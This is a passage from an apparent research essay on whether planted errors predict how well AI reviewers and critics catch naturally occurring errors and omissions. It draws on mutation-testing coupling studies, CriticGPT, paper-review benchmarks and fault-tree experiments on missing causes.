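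These figures don't show how often wrong algorithms are uncoupled in general, because Just and colleagues sorted only the uncoupled faults into types. Some of the 262 coupled faults may also have been wrong algorithms. The sample also leaves out faults that developers never noticed or that no automated test could reproduce. Such faults are probably coupled less often, in which case 73% is too high for real faults as a whole.

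### Evidence from Google

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, ran a similar analysis on 1,502 bugs that developers at Google had marked as high priority. They generated almost 400,000 mutants of the lines that the fixes changed. They counted a bug as coupled if the tests that came with the fix caught a mutant that the earlier tests had missed. This was true of 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. The earlier tests had already run the buggy code, so the result is not explained by the new tests running code that the earlier ones had not reached.

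Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. Fourteen needed a stronger operator, 13 needed a new one, and no operator, existing or new, suited the other 23. On this small sample, a better catalogue of operators could help with about half of the uncoupled bugs, more than in the earlier study. But many bugs in the sample came from using the wrong name for something, and operators that swap names can quadruple the number of mutants. Google's tool shows at most seven mutants per file, because developers would probably stop using it if it showed too many. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps programmers to check whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they have chosen the right one.

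If 70% of natural errors are coupled and a test suite catches 90% of those, it catches between 63% and 93% of all natural errors, depending on how many of the rest it catches. A tester who knew nothing about coupling would have a much wider range. But the 90% is an assumption, since coupling makes a suite with a high mutation score more likely to catch a fault and does not guarantee that it will.

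### How many mutants behave like real faults

Individual mutants are much less informative than these percentages might suggest. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad (2023) studied 144 real faults from five Java projects. They generated 32,002 mutants by applying 31 mutation operators to the lines developers had changed to fix each fault. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, for the same reasons.

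Only 9.92% of the mutants met this standard. Another 9.03% made those tests fail for the same reasons but also made other tests fail. About a fifth of the mutants did not compile, and 18% passed every test. Still, about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. The proportion ranged from 27% in a compiler to 60% in a mathematics library.

The 9.92% is compatible with the earlier 73% because Just and colleagues checked whether a fault was linked to any mutant at all, while Gay and Salahirad measured how many mutants closely imitated a fault, using a stricter definition of coupling. The average also depends heavily on the catalogue of operators. One operator, which replaces a function's return value, produced 58% of all the mutants. A different mix of operators could give a quite different figure for the same faults.

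It may be enough for mutation testing that one mutant in ten closely resembles a real fault, because the tool can make hundreds of mutants for each fault. Tests of AI reviewers use far fewer planted errors. *FLAWS* kept one per paper, and Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark has about 45. If a similar proportion held for papers, most single planted errors would not closely resemble the natural errors near them.

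### Ranking and predicting

A mutation score can be useful for ranking test suites even if it is a poor estimate of how many real faults they catch. But larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more real faults because they contain more tests. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection was weak once they controlled for suite size. Just and colleagues controlled for which code the tests ran, but not for the number of tests.

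*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) reports a more mixed result for tests written by language models. Among suites with the same number of tests written by the same model, mutation score correlated only weakly with finding real bugs. When the researchers compared different models' average results, the correlation was about 0.7 for suites of three or five tests, but it fell below 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant with a normalised version of the score.

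A tester might therefore be able to use planted errors to find the best critic among several AI models, but not to predict which of one model's reviews will catch a given natural error. Planted errors are more helpful for comparing critics than for estimating how many errors the best one misses.

### Planting faults before or after training

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured coupling in neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. They compared two ways of planting a fault. Pre-training mutation alters the training code or data before the network is trained, for example by mislabelling some examples. Post-training mutation alters the finished network, for example by blocking some of its artificial neurons.

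Training involves chance, so the researchers trained each network five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the fault. Let m(t) be the probability that input t exposes the mutant, and f(t) the probability that it exposes the real fault. They then calculated two measures:

coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

behavioural similarity = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t)).

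Suppose every probability is 0 or 1, ten inputs expose the mutant, 30 expose the real fault, and six expose both. Coupling strength is 6/10, or 0.6, because six of the ten inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Similarity is only 6/34, or about 0.18, because the denominator includes all 34 inputs that expose either one, and 24 of those expose only the real fault.

The actual results for 86 real faults were close to this. Most pre-training operators had a median coupling strength of 0.5 to 0.6 and a median similarity of about 0.15 to 0.25. Post-training operators reached at most about 0.5 for coupling and stayed below 0.2 for similarity. Pre-training mutants had equal or higher median coupling than post-training mutants for 56 of the 86 faults.

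The likely reason is that people make their mistakes in the code and the data, and training then spreads the effects through the network. The tool that planted faults before training also used operators based on studies of real mistakes. If the same is true of research reports, testers should plant errors earlier in the work. For the reading-club report, a tester could change how the software scores the recordings, rerun the analysis and have someone write up the results. The report would then contain the symptoms the flaw really causes. This would take much longer than editing a sentence in the finished report, just as planting faults before training took days of computing for some of the networks.

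### From program tests to reviewers

Some of this evidence should carry over to human and AI reviewers of arguments, because a deep flaw in a study can also leave a simple symptom. If the analysts had given the club's places to the first 60 applicants, those pupils might have started at 90 words a minute and the others at 74. A reviewer who routinely compares starting scores would notice the gap even if she had never thought about order of application. A tester who plants mismatched starting scores would therefore learn something about whether a reviewer can catch this flaw.

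But a test suite catches faults by running the program. A wrong sign and a wrong algorithm can both change the output and make the same test fail, whether or not anybody understands why. A reviewer of a paper has to follow the algebra to find the wrong sign and think about the purpose of the study to find an unsuitable measure. These are different abilities, and a reviewer may have only one of them. The best system in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, was much better at finding experimental errors than surface errors.

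A program test also needs an expected answer that does not come from the faulty code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three software projects and had language models write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, had the faulty behaviour as their expected result, so they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault.

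A reviewer who judges the reading-club report only by its own definition of reading ability can make the same mistake. Coupling does not help here, because the flaw leaves no symptom that a reviewer could detect using the report's own standard. Faults of missing code may also leave few symptoms, and Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, found that they made up most of the errors that survived until late in large software projects.

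The original hypothesis also concerns tests that catch all the simple errors, and even the best AI reviewers fall well short of that. When a test suite misses some mutants, programmers can see which ones and write tests for them. A reviewer's overall recall doesn't identify the errors she missed, and those may be the ones most closely linked to conceptual flaws.

To measure coupling in reviewers directly, researchers could take papers with known natural errors, plant further errors in them, and have many reviewers read each paper. They could then check, for each type of natural error, whether reviewers who catch more planted errors are also more likely to catch the natural one.

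## How AI critics do on planted and on naturally occurring errors

Several groups have tested AI critics on both planted and natural errors, though usually in different documents. Critics often do worse on the natural ones. This may be because natural errors are harder to catch, but the two sets also tend to differ in subject, severity and how the errors were identified.

### CriticGPT

Leike advised taking a real response and making it worse. He and other OpenAI researchers tried this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained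 CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

The programmers could run an existing critic while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has about a 27% chance of passing this check (1 − 0.9³), and one that it catches half the time has about an 88% chance. The researchers did not enforce the check strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

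CriticGPT could have been trained on unaltered answers instead of altered ones. But many unaltered answers contain no serious error, and a programmer may struggle to verify an obscure complaint or to notice what a critique has left out. Programmers agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a particular bug. Critics trained without any altered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

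The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a person had already given a low rating, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. They were less severe on average than the planted bugs and easier for people to find, whereas the usual worry is that planted errors are too easy. The collection method partly explains this, because it excluded any bug that every human rater had overlooked.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the humans spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs. The lead may be smaller on natural bugs because people had already shown that they could find them. Preferences also depend on style, so neither figure measures recall.

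Training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. The researchers attribute this partly to CriticGPT's greater caution and smaller training budget. When they added a search step that generated many critiques and chose among them, CriticGPT's critiques were more complete than ChatGPT's for both planted and natural bugs. Still, the choice of planted errors can influence what a critic looks for as well as what a test measures.

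McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that a critic trained mostly on planted bugs can find natural errors of other kinds, though the test didn't measure recall.

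In one test, people had 20 minutes to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one on difficult programming puzzles, which ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

The researchers acknowledge that their planted bugs are quite different from the errors language models naturally make. They also did not study bugs spread over many lines, and most of the programs were short. The gains on both sets are therefore weak evidence that CriticGPT would notice a flawed design in a large program.

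### Contradictions and withdrawn papers

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and natural errors in research papers. The researchers, mostly from Sakana AI, took 257 papers from five AI conferences and had an AI model map each one as a network of claims, evidence and methods. In this network, a main claim has distance 0, a result that directly supports it has distance 1, and so on. A second model then rewrote one passage at each distance to contradict the original point. The resulting 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction, make up the Contradiction Benchmark.

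Teo and colleagues tested their reviewing systems on natural errors using 211 papers from WithdrarXiv-Check, a collection introduced in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025). The collection consists of papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. It includes only papers whose withdrawal notes described a specific error that a reader could detect from the paper alone. An AI judge decided whether each review identified exactly the problem in the note or, under a looser rule, a similar one.

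The developers of Multi-Layered Review compared it with three earlier systems. Their system has Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 go through a paper three times before writing a review.

| Share of errors found (%) | Contradictions of a main claim | All contradictions | Withdrawn papers, exact match | Withdrawn papers, similar problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review, four reviews pooled | 73.4 | 41.0 | – | – |
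| Multi-Layered Review, one review | 60.8 | 28.3 | 16.1* | 26.1* |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| AgentReview | 14.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| LLM-Review | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

*Assuming one review per withdrawn paper.

The fall from 73% to 16% is weak evidence that success on planted errors is a poor guide to success on natural ones, because the 73% pools four reviews and counts only the most central contradictions. A single review found 28% of all the contradictions, close to the 26% for withdrawn papers under the looser rule.

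It isn't obvious which planted figure makes the fairer comparison. An error that leads authors to withdraw a paper is serious, which is a reason to compare it with contradictions of a main claim. But distance in the network measures a statement's position in the argument, and a faulty lemma several steps from the main theorem can still invalidate the theorem. Main claims are probably also easier to check, because authors tend to repeat them in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, which gives a reviewer several chances to notice if one copy has changed.

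Not all the earlier systems do worse on natural errors. AI Reviewer found 6.5% of all the planted contradictions but 9% of the exact flaws in withdrawn papers. Multi-Layered Review came first on both sets, so the planted errors identified the best system, but they exaggerated its lead. Multi-Layered Review found about six times as many contradictions as the next system when it pooled four reviews, but less than twice as many exact flaws in withdrawn papers.

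### Other explanations for the gap

All the altered papers were about AI, while half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics. Yet Multi-Layered Review found the exact flaw in 16% of the withdrawn computer science papers and 17% of the mathematics papers. Under the looser rule, it did better in computer science (35%) than in mathematics (25%), but there were only 31 computer science papers.

Paper length explains a little more. The system normally treats only the first ten pages as main text, so it may not have read some of the flawed passages. On withdrawn papers of ten pages or fewer, it found 18% of the flaws exactly and 32% under the looser rule.

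Vague withdrawal notes also lower the score. One note mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. The review said that the paper did not convincingly establish Lemmas 7 and 9, and the judge did not count this as an exact match. The looser rule is meant to credit such reviews, but it may also credit a reviewer who objects to the right part of a proof for the wrong reason.

Clumsy writing could make the planted errors too easy to catch, but it probably doesn't account for the gap alone. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Suppose that 34% of the main-claim contradictions were incoherent and that a single review caught all of them for that reason. It would still have caught about 41% of the rest, since (60.8 − 34)/66 is about 0.41.

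Even planted errors that look natural can be unrepresentative as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of 196 AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the AI-written errors as more plausible than real ones. But the AI had mostly produced clean, textbook mistakes with a single cause, while real students' errors were messier.

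The age of the model can't explain why one system did worse on withdrawn papers, since Claude Sonnet 4 read both sets. But the instructions may matter. Teo and colleagues asked for a full review, whereas Zhang and Abernethy asked models to list up to five critical problems. With the same judge, OpenAI's o3 found 50% of the flaws in their test papers, compared with 16% for Multi-Layered Review. The model accounts for some of this difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet found only 12% from the same PDF files. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) kept the model the same and changed the instructions. When the instructions included verification, Pixtral-Large's detection rate rose from 14% to 25% with one form of input and from 18% to 25% with the other.

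The choice of judge can matter just as much. Zhang and Abernethy had two models grade the same o3 reports on PDFs. o3 caught 80% of the flaws according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 50% according to o3 itself. Gemini sometimes invented a connection between a reported problem and the authors' note.

The most important remaining difference is probably the type of error. A reviewer can find a planted contradiction by comparing it with the statements the tester left intact, but a mistaken proof may conflict with nothing else in the paper, so the reviewer has to work through the mathematics. Testers can also plant faulty proof steps, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The results of Teo and colleagues are therefore a good reason not to treat contradictions as representative of serious errors, but a weaker reason to distrust planted errors in general.

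### Published errors and newer models

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built entirely from natural errors, with 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The researchers drew the errors from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and kept only those that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1%. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a listed error, and the researchers counted the rest as false alarms.

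Detection rates differ widely between types of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. These two types make up 64 of the 91 errors, and only two errors concern the setup of an experiment. Natural errors therefore don't necessarily test for conceptual flaws. Son and colleagues included only errors that a reader could locate in the paper and that its authors admitted, which favours errors that are also easy to plant.

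Newer systems have done much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) uses a selection of 29 equation and proof errors from its mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 90%. This is strong evidence that current AI can find serious natural errors in mathematics.

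The improvement since SPOT's original results is hard to measure. Jayaram and colleagues compare their figures with o3's 21%, but o3 was also tested on duplicated images and other errors that they left out. Their grader also accepted logically equivalent descriptions of an error, while the original grader was stricter. And the errors had been public for a year, so the newer model's training data could have included them.

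Google also offered the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences, ICML and the theoretical computer science conference STOC. In a survey, 35% of 733 ICML authors and 12% of 124 STOC authors said that it had identified theoretical problems that took them more than an hour to fix. The survey could therefore include natural errors that nobody had known about beforehand. But the authors who answered may not be typical, and nobody knows how many errors the tool missed in their papers.

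Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 unaltered manuscripts that *Nature* and related journals later published. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same as another human reviewer (26%). So GPT-5.2 does well on real manuscripts when experts judge its criticisms, but the overlap figures don't measure recall, the share of a manuscript's faults that a reviewer finds, because the human reviews don't list every fault and some of their criticisms are mistaken.

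In November 2026, the best system Litvak tested caught 71 of 100 planted errors. That is higher than many of the figures above for natural errors, but the papers, errors and systems are all different.

### The same type of error, planted and real

A stricter comparison uses planted and naturally occurring errors of the same type. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) makes this comparison for software that learns to find bugs. One type of error it covers is variable misuse, where a programmer uses the wrong variable, as if someone used a pupil's first score instead of the second in the reading-club analysis.

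Researchers trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions (short sections of a program) and functions with a planted variable misuse. It was almost perfect on new functions with planted bugs. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones from public code, recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision, the share of the detector's reports that were correct, fell by 7. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3%.

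Precision fell so far because real bugs are rare. Suppose one function in 2,000 has a bug, and a detector catches 40% of bugs but wrongly flags 1% of correct functions. For every 2,000 functions, it will report about 20 false alarms and, on average, 0.4 real bugs, so about 2% of its reports will be correct. In a test where half the functions have bugs, about 98% of the same detector's reports would be correct.

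The fall in recall is more relevant here, because the planted and real bugs were of the same type. The planted bugs were random swaps of variables, and real programmers probably confuse variables in less random ways. The detector had also learned to recognize bugs from planted examples. A general-purpose AI model that has not trained on a test's planted errors may show a smaller fall. CriticGPT, which did train on planted bugs, is more like the detector.

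He et al. got much better results by training in two stages, first on planted bugs and then on a few hundred real bugs among a large amount of correct code. Neither stage worked as well alone, so planted bugs helped with training but did not replace real ones.

Planted errors that closely imitate natural ones may not be enough for training either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training models on planted reasoning errors did not teach them to correct themselves, even though the planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made naturally. This is only indirect evidence about critics, because correcting one's own reasoning is a different task from reviewing someone else's paper.

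*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers collected 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* and used a program to plant similar errors in other *Nikkei* articles by changing names, dates, numbers and units. They then tested GPT-5.4 on the planted errors and on 147 of the real ones, all of which an editor could fix by replacing a word or number. GPT-5.4's F1 score, which combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 100%, was 52% on the planted errors and 17% on the real ones.

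This gap is harder to dismiss than the one between AI conference papers and withdrawn mathematics papers, because the model, newspaper and form of error were the same or similar. But the mix of errors still differed. The researchers did not plant near-synonyms, such as "sales" for "operating profit", because such swaps often left the sentence true. More importantly, only the real errors had been through *Nikkei*'s editors, who missed them.

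An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose writers make 100 errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Editors catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and an AI critic independently catches the same percentages, so the critic's recall over all 100 is 50%. The editors catch 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones. On those 50, the critic's recall is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/50, or 68%. On the 50 that the editors miss, it is (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2)/50, or 32%.

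All 100 errors are natural, and the critic is the same throughout. OpenAI's natural bugs resemble the errors the editors caught, and *Nikkei*'s corrections resemble the ones they missed. A tester who compared planted errors with only one of these groups could conclude that natural errors are easier or harder than planted ones, when the difference came from how people collected the natural errors.

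### A test that would isolate the difference

To find out whether planting itself makes errors easier or harder to catch, researchers would need to compare planted and natural errors in the same papers. Papers that exist in both a flawed and a corrected version would suit this best. The researchers would give a critic three versions of each paper:

1. The original, with its natural error.
2. The corrected paper, to measure false alarms.
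3. The corrected paper with a planted error of the same type and severity.

The critic would read each version separately, with the same instructions and the same number of attempts. A judge who did not know which errors were planted would grade the reports. The difference in recall between the first and third versions would measure the effect of planting.

The two errors in each pair would have to do similar damage. If the natural error invalidates the main theorem, the planted one should too. They should also be about equally easy to spot, so if the natural error contradicts nothing else in the paper, neither should the planted one. Ideally, the natural errors would have been found by some means other than reading the paper closely, such as a failed attempt to repeat the experiment. Otherwise they will mostly be errors that readers can spot.

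Such a test would need many papers. SPOT has 59 errors that led to published corrections rather than retractions. With 59 papers, one error in each, and recall near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points if the two results were independent. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 770 papers. The test would need fewer papers if the same ones tended to be difficult in both versions, because the researchers could compare each paper with itself.

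This design suits local errors much better than conceptual flaws. A corrected version of the reading-club report, for example, would be a different study.

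## Omitted considerations

The reading-club report doesn't mention the mathematics help that pupils gave up to attend, so there is no faulty sentence about it to point to. Any piece of work omits countless things, and hardly any of them matter, so a tester who wants to count an omission as an error has to show that this one did. A reasonable standard is whether a reader who learned the missing fact would change the conclusion. If the club's pupils fell behind in mathematics by as much as they gained in reading, the district might close the club or move it to another hour, but if they kept up, the recommendation would stand. Nobody measured their mathematics, so the tester can't tell how serious the omission is.

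A paper's authors can sometimes settle whether an omission matters. *AblationBench* (2025) includes 5,960 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, whose reviewers had asked for a missing ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In a sample of 50 papers, 41 had authors who accepted the suggestion as valid and acted on it. That is fairly good evidence that most of these omissions mattered, although authors who want a paper accepted have a reason to agree with its reviewers. The collection also leaves out any omission that every reviewer overlooked.

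### Planting by deletion

Suppose a more careful report on the reading club gave the pupils' mathematics marks and warned that the club had replaced their extra help. A tester could plant an omission by deleting the marks and the warning, then see whether a reviewer asks what the pupils gave up to attend. She could also delete the comparison with the 60 pupils who did not attend, or a paragraph about another possible cause of the gains. She would know exactly what was missing, and the analysts' decision to include it is some evidence that it matters.

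Deleting something completely is harder than it sounds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model, acting as a judge, would notice when a doctor's notes of a consultation left something out. Other AI programs now draft many of these notes from a recording, and they often omit things. The researchers listed the facts that each transcript established, repaired a reference note to include them, and then removed one fact.

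About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other AI models. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

Deleting text to plant a flaw can also leave a clue that something is missing. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced LimitGen, a test for which GPT-4o planted 1,000 limitations in 500 papers about language technology. In one example, GPT-4o removed all comparisons with earlier systems from a paper on recognising emotions. The altered passage still reports an improvement of 1.99% but no longer mentions what the new system improved on. A reviewer could notice this gap without knowing which earlier systems the paper should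 have covered.

The tester also has to decide which deletions are serious. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models, asked to grade the importance of facts without guidance, agreed only slightly more than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66, though graders that agree can still be wrong about which facts matter.

To ensure that the planted limitations were important, Xu and colleagues chose strong papers and asked human validators to confirm that each limitation was the most critical one in its area, such as experimental design. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it also fills the test with conspicuous gaps in otherwise good papers. A reviewer who finds those may still miss a subtle gap in a mediocre paper.

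### A car that fails to start

Psychologists used deletion to study human judgement long before anyone tested AI reviewers. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start, a diagram that sorts the possible causes into branches. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

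*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the wording and the results. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and used a tree of possible causes to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

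If people allowed for what was missing, those shown a pruned tree would give "other" the same share that people shown the full tree gave to "other" and the three missing branches combined. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
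|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, students who could see the omitted branches assigned them 39 percentage points. Students who could not see them gave "Other" only 6.2 points more, about a sixth of that, and gave most of the rest to the branches still on the page. The battery's share went from 26% to 43%, for example, and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%.

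Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students, but their figures show a slightly larger difference than that suggests. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. This difference could be due to chance, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one.

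A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is more worrying for people who review reports, because a report that mentions only two of five threats to its conclusion might likewise seem sounder than one that mentions all five.

### Why people overlook the missing branches

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported the same bias among managers. They linked it to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Few examples come to mind for a category labelled "all other problems".

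Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other explanations for why people overlook branches missing from a fault tree. One was that the categories are ambiguous, so when the ignition branch is missing, people may count a bad electrical connection under "battery". The other was credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the bias. If this carries over to reviewing, telling reviewers to be more suspicious of authors will not help much.

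Dubé-Rioux and Russo's remedy was to have people generate further causes before estimating. But in the later *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. Producing many causes felt difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few were left. This happened mainly with people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled, so a long list should help an expert reviewer more than a novice.

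The same work found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully allow for the missing branches. The mechanics' results fit this finding better than they fit the claim that experts do no better than anyone else.

Unlike reviewers, the students in the fault-tree task were not asked to name what was missing. Many who gave "other" 14% could surely have thought of the ignition if asked. The experiments therefore show that people don't allow for missing causes unprompted, not that they can't think of them. A reviewer with a checklist might do much better.

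Testers are prone to the same mistake. A catalogue of error types has missing branches too, so a tester who guesses what share of errors falls outside it will probably guess too low. Philosophers of science face a related difficulty with the "catch-all hypothesis", the possibility that the truth is some theory nobody has proposed.

### Missing code

Programmers also leave things out. In *Mutant Quality Indicators*, Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon studied 3,902 faulty programs submitted to online programming contests, each paired with a corrected version. For each fault, they looked for mutants that only fault-revealing tests could catch. A programmer who writes a test to catch such a mutant will also find the real fault.

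They report that almost half of the faults related to missing code were only weakly linked to mutants. These were mainly missing conditions, where a programmer wrote "if A" but needed "if A or B". In 17 of the 20 classes of fault they compared, at most 35% of the faults lacked a useful mutant. Those 17 include classes where the programmer had left out a whole statement, so missing code is not always a blind spot.

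The link is probably weak because the researchers made their mutants from the faulty programs, as a programmer would have to do in practice. Suppose the reading-club program skips pupils who missed the second reading but should also skip those who changed schools. A mutation tool can delete or alter the condition about missed readings, but it can't delete the condition about changing schools, because nobody wrote it. Just and colleagues, by contrast, made their mutants from corrected programs, where a deletion can recreate the original omission. A tester who plants errors in a research paper usually has no corrected version to work from.

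### AI reviewers and missing content

AI models can have trouble spotting deletions even when they can see the original text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a model an original document and a copy with parts removed, and asks what is missing. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two texts. According to Fox and colleagues, models scored between 86% and 99.5% at spotting insertions, depending on the kind of document, but their scores were 57% lower on average for deletions. *AbsenceBench* does not cover subtler absences, such as a missing step in an argument, and predicts that more realistic settings will be harder.

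Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges detect such omissions in their medical notes. They had eight versions of an AI judge score each flawed note and the same note without the flaw, and recorded how often the flawed one got the worse score, counting ties as half. Guessing would produce 50%. The rate was 79% to 94% when something had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% when something had been left out. Asking the judges to assess completeness as well as accuracy helped only slightly.

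These judges had to answer without reasoning first. When one of them could reason at length, its result on a smaller set of omissions rose from 57% to 67%. A different procedure reached 79% on the same set without extended reasoning at the checking stage. An AI model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checked whether the note contained each one. The judge therefore answered a series of questions about particular facts instead of the open question "is anything missing?"

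In practice, a judge sees one note without a complete version to compare it with. A fuller version of the procedure, which also grades how important each fact is, flagged 25% of notes with an omission and 3% of complete notes. A single prompt that told a reasoning model to list and check the facts flagged 37% and 6%, respectively. Both did much better than the eight simple judges but still missed most of the omissions.

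Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scores on altered text could predict performance on omissions less well for AI critics than for people.

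Listing and checking works for medical notes because the transcript contains everything that belongs on the list. Someone reviewing the reading-club report has no transcript, so she has to know what a good trial of a reading club would cover, or find out from other trials.

LimitGen provides some evidence that AI reviewers lack this outside knowledge. GPT-4o identified 52% of the planted limitations, while human experts identified 86% of a sample. When the researchers gave GPT-4o extracts from related papers, its score rose to 64%. Related papers helped most with experimental design, probably because they mention the field's usual datasets and comparisons.

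Those figures need careful interpretation because only some of LimitGen's planted limitations are deletions, while others replace a suitable method or dataset with an unsuitable one. The models were also told which aspect of the paper to examine, had three attempts, and got credit for naming the right type of limitation even if the details were vague. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap between it and the experts is weak evidence about current critics.

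False alarms matter here too, because a critic that always asks for more comparisons will be right about every paper from which the tester has removed some. Kim and colleagues record 37 cases in which an AI reviewer said something was missing when the manuscript contained it. Sometimes the information was in another section or in the supplementary files. The researchers blame the way the reviewer summarised what it had read when there was too much text to hold at once.

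### What the original also lacks

If a critic doesn't notice that a tester has removed the comparison group from a trial report, it will probably not notice when analysts never had one, so failing a deletion test is informative. Passing one is informative mostly about considerations that people in the field usually think of, because testers can only delete what authors have included. For example, if reports on reading clubs never discuss lost mathematics lessons, testers can't delete that discussion to see whether a critic notices the omission.

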